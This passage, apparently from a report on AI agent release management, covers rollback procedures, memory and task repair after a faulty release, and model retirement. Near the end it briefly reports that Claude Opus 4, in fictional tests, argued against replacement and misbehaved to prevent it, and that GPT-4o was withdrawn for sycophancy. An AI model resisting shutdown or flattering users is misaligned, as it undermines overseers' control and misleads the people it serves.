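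Suppose release 43 turns out to refuse valid refunds. An engineer and a tester could sign release 42 again with counter 8, but this would reopen the security hole on every host that installed it. It would also let a thief with the Director's keys order hosts to install that release at any time, until the retailer moved the fleet to a release with counter 9. If the refund fault is tolerable for a day, the retailer would do better to build release 44 from release 42 plus the security fix. If release 43 is doing serious harm, the signers have to decide whether that harm is worse than the risk of signing release 42 again.

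### Genuine updates refused as rollback attacks

The protection can also block updates from an operator who is not trying to return to an earlier version. Torizon, an update service for small industrial computers, uses Uptane. Lloyd reported on Torizon's support forum, in *Failed to update Director metadata*, that a third of the targeted devices still rejected a bulk update after five attempts. One of those devices logged the reason as "Rollback attempt".

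Each device has its own numbering for the Director's orders. The last order was number 13 on the failing device and number 10 on an updated device. Torizon's staff suspected that someone had set up the failing devices again as new ones. The server then restarted their numbering at 1, but one component on each device still stored the higher number from before and rejected genuine orders with lower numbers.

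The staff suggested deleting a small database file on every failing device, which Lloyd wanted to avoid because there were hundreds of them. Alternatively, Lloyd could keep sending updates, each of which raised the server's number by one, until it passed the number the component had stored. The device in the log accepted the update on the eighth attempt, and by the eleventh only 4% of the targeted devices were still failing. This fits the staff's explanation, though Lloyd had also found other faults, such as timeouts, on some devices.

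The retailer could cause the same problem by rebuilding its Director from an old backup, which would restart the numbering below the last number its hosts stored. If a third of its hosts then rejected an emergency rollback, more than 3,300 agents would keep running the faulty release. The retailer should therefore practice rollbacks on real hosts, including some it has rebuilt, and use the installed-version reports to check which hosts returned to the earlier version.

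### Preparing before the release

Lonkar recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure, because restoring an old prompt may not restore the old behavior. The operator may also need to restore the earlier configuration, tool versions, feature switches and routing. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a 2026 survey, also counts permissions and approval rules as part of a release. If the retailer let release 42 change delivery addresses, returning to release 41 should remove that permission.

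The retailer should also restore all of release 41. If it restored only the old weights, they would run with release 42's new prompt line, which nobody has tested with those weights. Hosts that check the release manifest would not start that combination.

Rolling back takes time because each server has to load the old weights. Suppose the retailer has 100 servers, needs 90 of them to handle its traffic, and each server takes 10 minutes to load a model. It can reload only 10 servers at a time, so some customers will still get release 42 for 90 minutes. With 20 spare servers that already have release 41 loaded, it can reload 30 at a time and stop serving release 42 after 30 minutes. Spare servers are expensive, but the retailer needs them only until it trusts the new release.

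Software around the agent can also prevent a return to an earlier version. Amazon prepares for a rollback before every deployment, and its engineers have found that the most common obstacle is a change in how programs exchange or store data. In one example, two servers signal each other every five seconds, and each closes the connection if a signal is late. If an update lengthens the interval to ten seconds, servers running the old version will cut off those running the new one. This can happen during both the release and a rollback.

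Amazon splits such a change into two releases. The first makes every server tolerate ten-second gaps while still sending signals every five seconds. Engineers check that every server has the first release and usually wait a few days before the second changes the interval. They can then undo the second release safely, but they can't go straight back to the version before the first. The retailer would need the same two steps if a new harness sent refund requests in a different format. The refund system would first have to accept both formats.

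Amazon tests for such problems by updating half of a group of test servers, then the rest, and then rolling them back in the same two stages, with simulated traffic running throughout. Earlier tests missed faults because each service had only one server, or because all the servers changed at once, so the old and new versions never ran side by side.

An agent's credentials should stay the same when its version changes. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a design for safety-critical robots, points out that if each version had its own identity, every system that relied on it would need to be updated with the new one. Renewing certifications typically takes hours to days, which is too long in an emergency. In this design, the identity stays fixed during a canary release and its reversal. If the new version crashes, the software restores the old one before reporting the error, and it logs the rollback.

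### Triggers and decision rights

Operators should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, since people who have worked on a release for weeks may be slow to give it up. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests automatic triggers such as alerts about leaked data and abnormal patterns of tool calls.

A rollback trigger also needs a margin for chance variation. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* advises rolling back a prompt change immediately if user satisfaction drops or fewer answers meet the operator's rules. Without a margin, this trigger would reject at least half of all harmless changes, because chance alone makes a canary group look worse than its control group about half the time.

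*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tested automatic triggers on 13 data streams, using conventional predictive models that need retraining as the data changes. One trigger detected corrupted input and could act at once. Another compared the accuracy of the old and new models, so it had to wait for the correct answers. The retailer could likewise act at once on abnormal tool calls, but would have to wait for graded conversations before acting on wrongful refunds.

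After a rollback, the system in that study stopped retraining for a while. If corrupted data was the cause, it waited until the data recovered or a long time limit expired. If the new model was worse, an emergency could end the wait early. The retailer should likewise record why it rolled back. If release 42 failed because of a broken order database, engineers can redeploy it once the database works, but if the release itself was at fault, they have to build a new candidate.

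In the study, removing the canary stage and rollback gave better overall results on 11 of the 13 streams when retraining was counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction. Releasing a new agent version is a far greater burden than one wrong answer, so this finding is little evidence about whether agents need rollback. It does show that these safeguards have a drawback, because they delay good updates along with bad ones.

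These are possible rules for the retailer, with invented numbers:

| Event | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| An agent crashes or cannot start | Its host returns to release 41 | Software |
| The canary's failure rate is more than one percentage point above the control group's, even after allowing for chance | The canary group returns to release 41 | Software, with a review by staff afterward |
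| Staff confirm that an agent leaked a customer's data | The whole fleet returns to release 41 | Any one on-call employee |
| Refunds rise sharply for no known reason | Staff approve every refund until they find the cause | Any one on-call employee |
| The fleet has to go back past a raised counter | The signers choose between the old release and a repaired one | One engineer and one tester |

One person can roll the fleet back to release 41, although two had to approve the move to release 42. Release 41 has already passed its tests and approvals, and a needless rollback does little more than delay the retailer. The software should still notify other staff of every rollback, so that nobody can secretly move the fleet back and forth.

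### Five remedies compared

Operators can respond to a bad release in several ways:

| Remedy | Time to take effect | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt patch | Minutes | May only hide the fault, and creates an untested combination |
| Feature switch | Seconds to minutes | Removes something that users or other software may need |
| Routing to another model | Minutes, if that model is already loaded | The other model makes different mistakes |
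| Full rollback | Minutes to about a day | Brings back old faults and security holes |
| Corrected new release | A day to several weeks | May contain new faults, especially if staff hurry the tests |

A prompt patch works best as a temporary measure, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-4o before its 24-hour rollback. If hosts check manifests, a patch needs signatures too, so operators may want to test and sign one or two patches in advance, such as an instruction to pass all refund requests to human staff.

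A feature switch disables one part of the software and leaves the rest running. No other remedy is faster, but the software may never have run with that part off. Cloudflare's outage of December 5, 2025 started when engineers switched off a testing tool.

Routing can apply to all requests or only to risky ones. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether an operator could keep a new model and send the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old one. The difficulty is to identify requests that the old model would get right and the new one wrong. Two warning signals, the new model's own confidence and a comparison between the versions, gave these results:

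| Update | Test | Such requests found by confidence | Found by comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Math problems | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Programming | 15.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Programming | 0.0% | 29.4% |

Neither signal was better every time. Sending a request back to the old model also loses the correct answer when only the new model would have given it. The only clear net gain was 1.8 percentage points, from comparing versions on the Gemma update, and the researchers chose the better signal after seeing the results. An operator would have to choose a signal beforehand, so routing individual requests is not yet a dependable substitute for rollback. Routing a whole category, such as gift returns, is easier if tests have already shown that the new release handles it badly.

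*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) found that on-call engineers at Microsoft prioritized quick measures, such as rollback, over complete fixes. In records from June 2020 to February 2024, code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents it analyzed, but only 7.6% of the fixes changed code.

Incidents in generative AI services took 1.7 times as long to mitigate as those in Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen and colleagues connect the delay with how engineers learned of the incidents. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% elsewhere, and many reports had to move from one team to another. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may since have narrowed. Most of the serious incidents were slowdowns or failed deployments. Only 14.5%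 involved invalid output, which is closer to the faults that make an operator want to roll back an agent.

### Tesla's withdrawal of a driver-assistance update in 2021

Few operators publish how long a rollback took, but car manufacturers must report safety defects to the US government. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) gives dates for an update that went wrong within a day. The update reached up to 11,728 cars, whose owners had access to a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software.

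- **Saturday, October 23, 2021.** Tesla released version 2021.36.5.2 late in the day.
- **Sunday, October 24.** In the morning, owners began reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Within hours, Tesla canceled the update on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars it turned off collision warnings and emergency braking, returned the software to the nearest available version, or did both. By evening, engineers could reproduce the fault and had written a correction, which they tested overnight.
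- **Monday, October 25.** Tesla began sending out version 2021.36.5.3 and turned the safety features back on in cars that had installed it.
- **Friday, November 12.** By this date, every affected car had the corrected version or a later one.

The fault occurred when a car came out of a mode in which one of its two chips was asleep. The chips then failed to communicate properly, the neural networks that process video ran less consistently, and the software incorrectly estimated how other vehicles were moving. Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might have been related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

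Tesla combined three of the remedies: a feature switch, a rollback and a corrected release. The switch stopped the false braking but left drivers without automatic braking in a real emergency. In its account, Tesla does not say how many cars went back to an earlier version or how long that took.

Operators of language agents are unlikely to repair a fault this quickly. Drivers notice sudden braking at once, and Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault reliably. A fault that makes an agent slightly too generous with refunds is neither immediately obvious nor reliably reproducible.

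### An experiment with a simulated robot

Automatic rollback depends on detecting the fault, and a simple detector can miss it. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared a check before release with automatic rollback afterward, using a simulated two-armed robot that had to fit a peg into a hole. Four software modules took turns controlling the robot, and each round of training produced new versions of them.

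The researchers ran the experiment four times with different random starting points, for 13 rounds each. In rounds 5, 8 and 11 they damaged the new version by adding random noise to its weights, for a total of 12 damaged versions. They measured performance by the simulator's reward, a score for how well the robot was doing, and compared three policies:

- **Check before release.** The old and new versions each attempted the task 30 times. The new one went into use only if its average reward was no more than 10% below the old one's.
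- **Automatic rollback.** Every new version went into use, and the software restored the previous one if the reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.
- **No protection.** Every new version went into use and stayed there until the next round of training.

| | Check before release | Automatic rollback | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged versions caught | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | None |
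| Damaged versions caught in each run | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 0 | None |
| Average fall in reward in the damaged rounds | None | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| Undamaged versions rejected or reversed | 22.5% | None | None |

The check caught every damaged version, but this was an easy test because the researchers had chosen enough noise to make the damage obvious. Every damaged version scored at least 16% worse, well past the 10% limit. The rejection rate for undamaged versions is more useful to know. It averaged 22.5%, ranging from none in two of the runs to half in another. Some of those rejected versions may really have been worse, since training can also go wrong by itself.

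Automatic rollback caught an average of about 2.2 of the 3 damaged versions per run. In one run it caught none, because the reward fell by only 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%, within the 15% that the rule tolerated. When Qin and colleagues later tested smaller amounts of noise, rollback never triggered at any level up to two fifths of the original. Even when rollback worked, the damaged version had already been in use for a round.

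The same rule would be nearly useless to the retailer. Its agents normally succeed at 98% of tasks, so a 15% fall would leave them at 83.3%, with 73,500 extra failures a day. If the failure rate rose from 2% to 3%, the success rate would fall by only about 1% of its value. The retailer should set its limit on the failure rate instead, which would rise by 50% in the same case.

The experiment is good evidence that a fixed limit can repeatedly miss the same kind of fault, and that a check before release can prevent harm that rollback only cuts short. Both points should also hold for language agents, because they follow from how the two methods work. The percentages should not carry over, because random noise makes a robot clumsier at everything, whereas an update to a language agent may improve most tasks and spoil a few. The simulator also scored every attempt immediately and correctly. No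 such score exists for a support conversation, and users' ratings may even rise when the agent gets worse, as they did with GPT-4o. The simulated robot also started fresh on each attempt, while a real agent's stored notes and unfinished tasks remain after the release that produced them is gone.

Another part of the study shows how a badly chosen measure can mislead. A safety filter built to block dangerous movements removed at least 98% of the violations on five of six tasks, mostly by replacing the robot's commands with zeros. The robot never completed a task with the filter on. The retailer would make the same mistake with a trigger that counted only wrongful refunds, because an agent that refused every refund would never set it off.

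## Repairing what the faulty version left behind

A rollback replaces the software an agent runs, but leaves the agent's memory, its unfinished tasks and everything it has done for customers as the faulty release left them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) draws a similar distinction between an agent's knowledge and its changes to the outside world. The operator can always restore the knowledge to an earlier point because it is data, but the outside changes are only partly reversible, depending on the action.

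Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, measured both parts on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They changed an airline agent's system prompt and then restored the saved original. After the restoration, 95% of the test tasks had the same outcome as before the change, which matched the agreement between two runs of the unchanged agent, so the old behavior had fully returned. But while the new prompts were live, they had altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond chance variation, and the rollback could not undo those outcomes. Of the tasks that flipped, 20 went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success, so an operator who watched only the average success rate would hardly have noticed.

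Few researchers have worked on this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Memories and notes

Suppose release 42 saved a note that a customer has 60 days to return items, when the limit is 30. After a rollback, release 41 will read that note the next time the customer writes, and may grant a refund it would otherwise have refused.

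One protection is a *snapshot*, a full copy of the memory at one moment. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) describe a system that saves a snapshot at every write and can restore any of them by number. To test it, they let an agent take in a long series of conversations, returned its memory to an earlier point, and asked questions it should answer as if the later conversations had never happened. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the answers scored 36 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones. Searching the full memory for relevant passages instead scored 29, and only telling the model to ignore later information scored 2.

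Users can also ask ChronoMem in plain language to go back, for instance to before they mentioned a trip. ChronoMem picked the correct version only 20.5% of the time on one benchmark and less than 40% on the other, so an operator should rely on version numbers. Restoring a snapshot also discards everything the agent has learned since, including true facts such as a customer's new address. ChronoMem deletes the later versions when it restores an earlier one, so staff should copy them first.

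To remove only the faulty release's notes, the operator needs a record of which release wrote each one. *MemShift* (2026) attaches such a record to every *derived* memory, meaning one the agent worked out from other records, such as a summary. The record identifies the writer, the state of the sources at the time, and the version of the rule that produced the memory. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes another system, MemLineage, which signs each entry, links it to the entries it came from, and checks that ancestry before the agent takes a sensitive action. With links like these, the retailer could also find a summary that release 41 later based on one of release 42's notes. But an agent may read twenty notes and use one, so a log of what it read only approximates what it relied on, as *MemShift* points out.

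Once staff have found the bad notes, they have to keep the agent from reading them. Many memory systems keep withdrawn entries and mark them as invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark has any effect. They gave five memory systems a withdrawn company policy that allowed a harmful action, along with its replacement, and then asked an agent to make a decision. Two systems returned the withdrawn policy every time and ranked it above its replacement, although one of them, mem0, did so only after the researchers turned off its default filter. Agents using these two systems took the harmful action in 43% of 1,620 trials. Telling the agents to disregard outdated facts reduced this to 37%, and removing marked entries before the agents could read them reduced it to zero.

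That filter works only if someone has marked the entry. When the researchers announced the policy change only in ordinary prose, one system recorded the withdrawal in six of nine scenarios, another in four, and the other three in none. The retailer should therefore mark release 42's notes itself, using its record of who wrote them, instead of telling the agents that some notes are wrong.

LinkedIn's support agent leaves less to clean up, because its only memory between sessions is a set of versioned artifacts that engineers can roll back. Wang and colleagues explain that each refresh of its help articles creates a dated snapshot, and a pointer limits the agent's searches to the latest one without deleting the older content. When bad data got into a search index that would have taken hours to rebuild, LinkedIn recovered in minutes by redirecting queries to content it knew to be safe. The drawback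 is that the agent cannot continue a returning customer's earlier session.

### Unfinished tasks

A rollback usually interrupts some tasks partway through. In an ordinary update, the operator can let each task finish on the release that began it and give only new tasks to the new release. The agent's behavior then doesn't change in the middle of a customer's conversation, but both releases have to stay loaded until the last task on the old one ends, which may take days if someone is slow to reply. After a faulty release, letting tasks finish this way would keep them running on the faulty version, so the earlier release usually has to restart them or take them over.

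Whether a restart is safe depends on how far the task had got. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) interrupted simulated business tasks, such as changing a database or deploying a program, at different points. It studied technical failures, but a rollback can interrupt a task at the same points. The table shows how often two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered on four kinds of task, counting only trials in which the agent could do the task without an interruption.

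| What happened after the interruption | Interrupted before the action | Midway through it | After it, but before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| It repeated the call with a unique request identifier | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| The software checked the outside system before repeating anything | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Restarting worked equally well with every method if nothing had happened yet, and it never caused a duplicate in these trials. Tasks interrupted midway were the hardest to repair. Checking first helped with only one of the four kinds of task, where the software could detect that a new service was already running and only had to switch traffic to it. In another kind of task, a leftover lock file blocked every later attempt, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it.

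Many harnesses also save *checkpoints*, copies of an agent's conversation and progress from which it can resume. An agent restored to a checkpoint from before a payment has no record of having paid. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a system called Crab that answers the agent's repeated calls with stored responses, so that completed actions do not happen again.

### Payments and messages

A payment system can recognize a repeated request if both copies carry the same unique identifier. This works for conventional programs, which resend the same request, but a language model may write a new request with a different identifier. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a payment through a simulated bank, then restored the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent made up a new identifier each time, and the bank paid twice in all ten trials. The bank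 never paid twice in ten trials without a restored checkpoint.

The harness should therefore create the identifier. Sah and colleagues computed it from the task, the tool and the inputs, so that an identical call always got the same one. In a test on 12 kinds of task with lost confirmations, this raised the recovery rate only from 21% to 33%, because just three of the 12 services recognized the identifiers. When the researchers made all 12 recognize them, the rate rose to 97%, with no duplicates.

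If release 41 takes over a task from release 42 and words the reason for a refund differently, the identifier will also differ, because the reason is one of the inputs used to compute it. The retailer could avoid this by computing the identifier from only the order number and the returned item, which neither release can reword.

Identifiers prevent a second payment, but they do not help if the first one was wrong. That calls for a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as canceling a booking. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) automate this for agents:

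1. The software logs every tool call with its inputs and result.
2. If a call fails, the software tries it again and then looks for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If that fails too, it goes back through the log, starting with the latest action, and runs the compensating action for each. To cancel a flight, it takes the booking reference from the log.

The agent's developer or the tool's maker can specify which action undoes which. If neither has, a language model guesses. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, agents succeeded 97% of the time with this software and 82% without it, counting safely declined tasks as successes. In a harder test, the third of three flight bookings always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. It did so in two of three attempts with the software and in none without it. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every attempt failed with either setup.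 Three attempts are too few to rank the methods, but they show that automatic compensation is not yet dependable.

The software also treats any tool without a known compensating action as having no side effects, which is dangerous if the tool sends email. It starts a repair only when it detects an error, but a refund granted against the rules looks like a success. The retailer's staff have to start that repair themselves, though they can use the same kind of log.

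Leaving the repair to an agent's own judgment is riskier still. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that even the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had limited ability to restore an earlier state. The best open model succeeded less than 1% of the time. Someone also has to decide what the repair should achieve. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats recovery as both choosing a safe end state and finding the steps to reach it. After a wrongful refund, for example, the retailer could take the money back or let the customer keep it.

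Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email or revealing one customer's address to another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance by whether an operator can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorization for the last kind. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a shared vocabulary for declaring how reversible each tool call is, which would let a harness check this before making the call. An action can become harder to undo over time. If a second agent has already shipped a replacement because the first one approved a return, canceling the return is no longer enough.

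### Data in a new format

Release 41 stores customer notes as plain text. Suppose the retailer wants release 42 to store them as records, with separate fields for topic, fact and date. If the retailer makes this change in one step, release 41 will not be able to read anything release 42 has written.

The retailer can avoid this with the same two-release method that Amazon uses for changes in how servers signal each other. Amazon calls the two releases Prepare and Activate:

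1. **Prepare.** The retailer ships release 41.1, which can read both formats but still writes plain text. It can safely return to release 41, because no notes in the new format exist yet.
2. **Wait.** Staff confirm that every host runs release 41.1 and leave it in use for a few days.
3. **Activate.** The retailer ships release 42, which writes the new records. If release 42 misbehaves, the fleet returns to release 41.1, which can read all the notes.

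Later releases must be able to read plain text until the retailer has converted every old note, a process Amazon calls *backfilling*. Amazon also gives each data format a version number and stores that number with the data. Where possible, its programs keep any fields they don't recognize when they resave a record. Otherwise, release 41.1 might edit a note and erase the field that showed which release had written it.

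This method ensures that the old release can read the notes, but not that it will interpret them correctly. A conventional program usually reports an error when it is given an unfamiliar format, but a language model will interpret almost any text. Release 41 could therefore misread an abbreviation that release 42 had introduced, without any error appearing. The recovery check before release can reveal this if testers look at what release 41.1 does with the notes, not only whether it can read them.

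### Models trained on the faulty release's output

Operators increasingly train new models on records of their agents' work, as Wang and Qi's platform does. A later release trained on conversations from release 42 could learn the same fault. The retailer should label every training example with the release that produced it, so it can leave out those from release 42. It should label its regression tests the same way, because staff may have saved one of release 42's wrong answers as the correct one.

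If a model has learned from the bad examples, deleting them does not change the model. The retailer has to return to the weights from before that training and train again without the examples. If it has not kept those weights, it can only try to train the fault away. Wang and Qi tested the equivalent for prompts by hiding the original prompt and having a model write a correction. Three such corrections matched the original agent's outcomes on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, while two runs of the original matched each other on 98%. They did not test retrained weights, which may be easier or harder to correct. LinkedIn does not retrain models on its support data because that knowledge changes too quickly, so it avoids the problem.

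### The recovery package

Lonkar recommends assembling a recovery package for these repairs before a release. The package includes everything needed to restore the old release, details of which memory formats are compatible, and any steps needed to convert data back. If an update changes lasting memory, the operator also needs a snapshot or a reversible conversion. If it writes to outside systems, the operator needs compensating actions and a procedure for handling incidents. Lonkar also advises identifying irreversible actions before enabling the update and controlling them more strictly. This is sensible engineering advice, but Lonkar has not tried it on a real agent.

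### Six hours of release 42

In this invented case, release 42 ran on the canary group of 400 agents for six hours before staff discovered that it was granting some refunds against the rules. Each agent handles 50 tasks per day, so the release had handled about 5,000 tasks by then.

Staff first stop release 42, copy its logs and memory as evidence, and block every note it wrote. Only then do they start release 41, which could otherwise read the bad notes and base new ones on them. Next, they sort what is left:

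| What release 42 left | Number | What software can do | Cases left for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished tasks | 120 | Restart the 80 that had changed nothing, and pass 30 with only confirmed actions to release 41 | 10 with an action whose outcome is unclear |
| Refunds paid | 400 | Compare each with the return period, the price and earlier refunds | 60 that may break a rule |
| Refunds refused | 150 | Make the same comparison | 20 that the customer may have been owed |
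| Notes about customers | 1,200 | Have release 41 write new notes from the original conversations | 60 where the two versions disagree about money or a promise |
| Messages sent | All 5,000 conversations | Search for promises that do not match the order records | 30 possible false promises |

For the 30 tasks that release 41 takes over, the harness supplies the customer's messages and the log of completed actions, but not release 42's reasoning, which may contain the fault. Rewriting the notes instead of restoring a snapshot preserves facts that customers supplied during the six hours, such as a new address.

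Staff can easily overlook the refused refunds because a refusal leaves no payment to find. They should check these refusals even though the known fault is that the agent was too generous, because the same release may also have made it too strict with other customers.

Staff can cancel any wrongful refunds that the bank has not yet processed. For the rest, the retailer has to decide whether recovering the money is worth charging customers who did nothing wrong. If the agent promised a small refund in writing, letting the customer keep it may cost less than disputing it.

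At five minutes each, the 180 cases take 15 hours of staff time. Without records of which release wrote each note and made each payment, staff might have to read all 5,000 conversations, which would take more than 400 hours.

Most of these checks look for faults that staff already suspect. To look for others, staff could read 300 of the remaining 4,800 or so conversations, chosen at random. If they found no faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the remaining conversations contained one. Almost 50 customers could still have a problem that nobody had found.

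## Deciding who controls the version an agent runs

An operator can roll back or repair a fleet only if it controls which version the agents run, and often several parties want that control. A model's developer wants everyone on a few recent versions, because each extra version costs money to run and older ones lack the newest safety measures. A business that builds on the model wants the version it tested to stay available until it has tested another. People who use an agent every day may want to keep the version they know, or at least be told before it changes. Regulators want evidence that a product still behaves as it did when they approved it, and they may want a dangerous version withdrawn at once.

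When a model's weights run on the developer's servers, the developer can switch the model off without customers' agreement. Customers then depend on the notice the developer has promised them.

### Pinning and retirement

Pinning an agent to one version of a model protects a business from unannounced changes, but the agent misses safety fixes. If the developer trains the next version to resist a new trick for extracting customer data, an agent pinned to the old version stays vulnerable. The protection lasts only until the developer retires the pinned version.

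OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialized variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. It can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. It gave the full six months for GPT-5. But on October 14, 2026, it gave only three months' notice for dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not appear to be specialized variants, and cited no safety or compliance reason in the notice. When a base model shuts down, so do customers' fine-tuned versions of it.

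In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Around autumn 2024, it promised six months for all but its oldest models. In late 2026, it gave 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5 and 61 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also gives most new models a date before which it does not expect to retire them, usually a year after release. Its retirement dates do not apply on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Claude service, which set their own.

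The retailer needs at least 16 days for its planned staged release. With 60 days' notice, it would have about six weeks before the release starts to test the replacement model and adapt its prompts. Two weeks' notice would be too short for even the staged release.

Developers retire models mainly to free up capacity. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, so it could bring an old model back, but it has not promised to make any available again. Claude Opus 3 is an exception. According to The Decoder, Anthropic retired it in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API.

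Retiring a model can also create a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and it misbehaved when the scenario left it no other way to prevent this. Anthropic now interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express, but it does not commit to acting on those preferences.

### Requests that fail and requests that move

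After Anthropic retires a model, requests to it return an error. Google sometimes sends requests for a retired model of its own to a newer one instead. According to the Gemini API changelog, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on October 8, 2026. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for only eight weeks. Requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash moved to Gemini 3.6 Flash on the same day.

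An error stops the agent, so staff notice it immediately. Redirection keeps the agent working, but it is a behavioral update that nobody at the business has tested or approved. Redirection is probably less harmful for an agent that summarizes news, but for one that pays refunds, the retailer might prefer an error, after which its harness could pass customers to human staff. The harness could raise that error itself by comparing the model name in each response with the pinned name and stopping if they differ, provided that the service reports the name accurately.

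Databricks, which resells access to other firms' models, aims to give its customers 30 days' notice of a model's retirement. If the developer announces a retirement only two weeks ahead, Databricks redirects requests to a similar model for two weeks after the retirement, and then requests fail. It does this only if the replacement has the same price and is backward compatible. Backward compatibility may mean only that the customer's software still works, so an agent could make different decisions after the redirect.

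Customers who rent a whole agent also depend on the provider's harness and tools. On September 17, 2026, Google replaced a preview of its Antigravity agent and scheduled the old version to shut down 18 days later. The new version's tools had different names and inputs, and it edited files by replacing ranges of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Customers who ran those tools on their own machines had to change their software before the shutdown.

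A business can limit the drawbacks of pinning by giving each pin an expiry date, much as TUF does for its signed records. The retailer could let a pin last 90 days and require staff to either test a newer version by then or sign a renewal that states a reason. A published security flaw in the pinned version would end the pin early.

### Google's redirection of a dated Gemini model in May 2025

On May 6, 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with "05-06" in its name, and described it as better at coding and at calling functions, which is how a model uses tools. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) announced that the previous version, "03-25", now pointed to the new one, so "no action is required to use the improved model". Developers had expected a model with a date in its name not to change.

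Many developers disagreed that it was an improvement. In the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one reported that their company's internal evaluations now failed in many cases and that responses took much longer. Another found that their system for comparing legal texts, built on an experimental version from March, no longer worked. Several missed the earlier model's willingness to tell them they were wrong. The person who started the thread said the name change mattered more than the quality of either model, because nobody can build reliably on a dated name that may later refer to a different model.

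Some users then found that Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses, still offered the original. They sent the same requests to both dated names there, with randomness set as low as possible, and compared the text, log probabilities and token counts. The results were completely different, so Vertex AI was apparently not redirecting the old name. Customers could get their tested model back by switching to Vertex AI.

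These complaints come from people unhappy enough to post, so we can't tell from them whether the new version was worse for most customers. Google had also labeled both versions as previews, which developers commonly change at short notice. But Google could have let customers choose when to move, either by letting requests for the old name fail or by keeping both versions running for a few weeks. It later redirected requests again. A reply in another thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, confirmed that requests for "05-06" now went to the general release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

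### The removal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) observed at the time that there was no transition period. Once an account received GPT-5, it lost access to the older models, and its existing conversations opened in GPT-5.

Users protested within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 it was again available by default to all paying users. Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed the model again, according to VentureBeat.

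On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It argued that newer models offered the warmth and help with creative work that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people.

How long people could keep the model depended on how they bought it:

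| Customers | Lost access to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Free users of ChatGPT | August 2025 |
| Individual subscribers | February 13, 2026 |
| Businesses and schools, in customized versions of ChatGPT | April 3, 2026 |
| Developers using dated versions through the API | January 14, 2027 (planned) |

The third date comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI has since given individual subscribers more time, announcing in May 2026 that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT after 30 days and o3 after 90. Enterprise and education customers can also temporarily turn on some older models while they adapt, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

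There was a safety argument for removing GPT-4o. OpenAI had already withdrawn an earlier version of it for sycophancy in April 2025. Fortune reported that its replacement had extra safeguards to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship some users had formed with GPT-4o. People who stayed on the old model didn't have these safeguards. VentureBeat described the view that the protest was itself a symptom of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement. Protest alone is weak evidence for this, since people also object when they lose a tool that simply works well.

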